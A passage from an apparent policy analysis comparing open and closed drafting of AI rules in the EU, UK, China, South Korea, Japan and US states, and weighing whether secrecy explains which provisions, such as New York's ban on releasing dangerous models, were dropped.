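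| EU code of practice | 13 independent experts | Over 1,000 participants | Yes | Commission and AI Board | Performance indicators; two compulsory risks |
| UK frontier AI bill | Technology department | AI Security Institute | No | Prime minister and cabinet committee | The whole bill, so far |
| China, generative AI measures | Internet regulator | Not known | Yes | Co-signing ministries | Guaranteed accuracy; assessment of every service |
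| South Korea, enforcement decree | Science ministry | Over 80 experts, by its own account | Yes | President | Lower threshold; immediate fines |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office | Expert study group | Interim report | Parliament | Duties on the largest developers |

Some cases support the critics. New York's ban on releasing dangerous models stayed in the bill through months of public debate until the governor's office removed it in private. White House officials dropped compulsory review before outsiders had a published text to defend. Britain has not published a draft of its bill, which has not progressed.

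Other cases show the opposite. New York and California dropped audit requirements from bills that anyone could read. South Korea published complete drafts twice and still kept the higher threshold. Private talks have also made rules stricter. The EU's negotiators lowered the compute threshold to a tenth of the figure in Spain's draft, and the power to halt a model was added to the FRONTIER Act between two published versions.

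The wishes of whoever could block the text seem to explain its content better than the openness of the drafting process does. California's drafters had just seen the governor veto a stronger bill. South Korea's ministry wanted its industry to grow. The EU code kept outside evaluation, perhaps because the Commission could have imposed binding rules if the code had failed. But such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and they rest on the same few cases.

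We can't separate the effect of openness from everything else that differed among the twelve cases. The cases are not independent either, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California, and South Korea looked at both California and the EU. The AI attacks of 2026 made strict rules more attractive regardless of the drafting process. Leaders may also choose secrecy because they have already decided to drop an option, in which case secrecy didn't cause them to drop it.

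The last column itself makes open drafting look worse than it is, because an open process leaves a record of what the drafters deleted, while the most closed case in the table has only "unknown". A better test would follow several options through the open and closed stages of the same rule, which would at least hold the subject and most of the participants constant. New York's law allows a small version of this test, and the result is mixed, since the audits were dropped in the open stage and the ban in the closed one.
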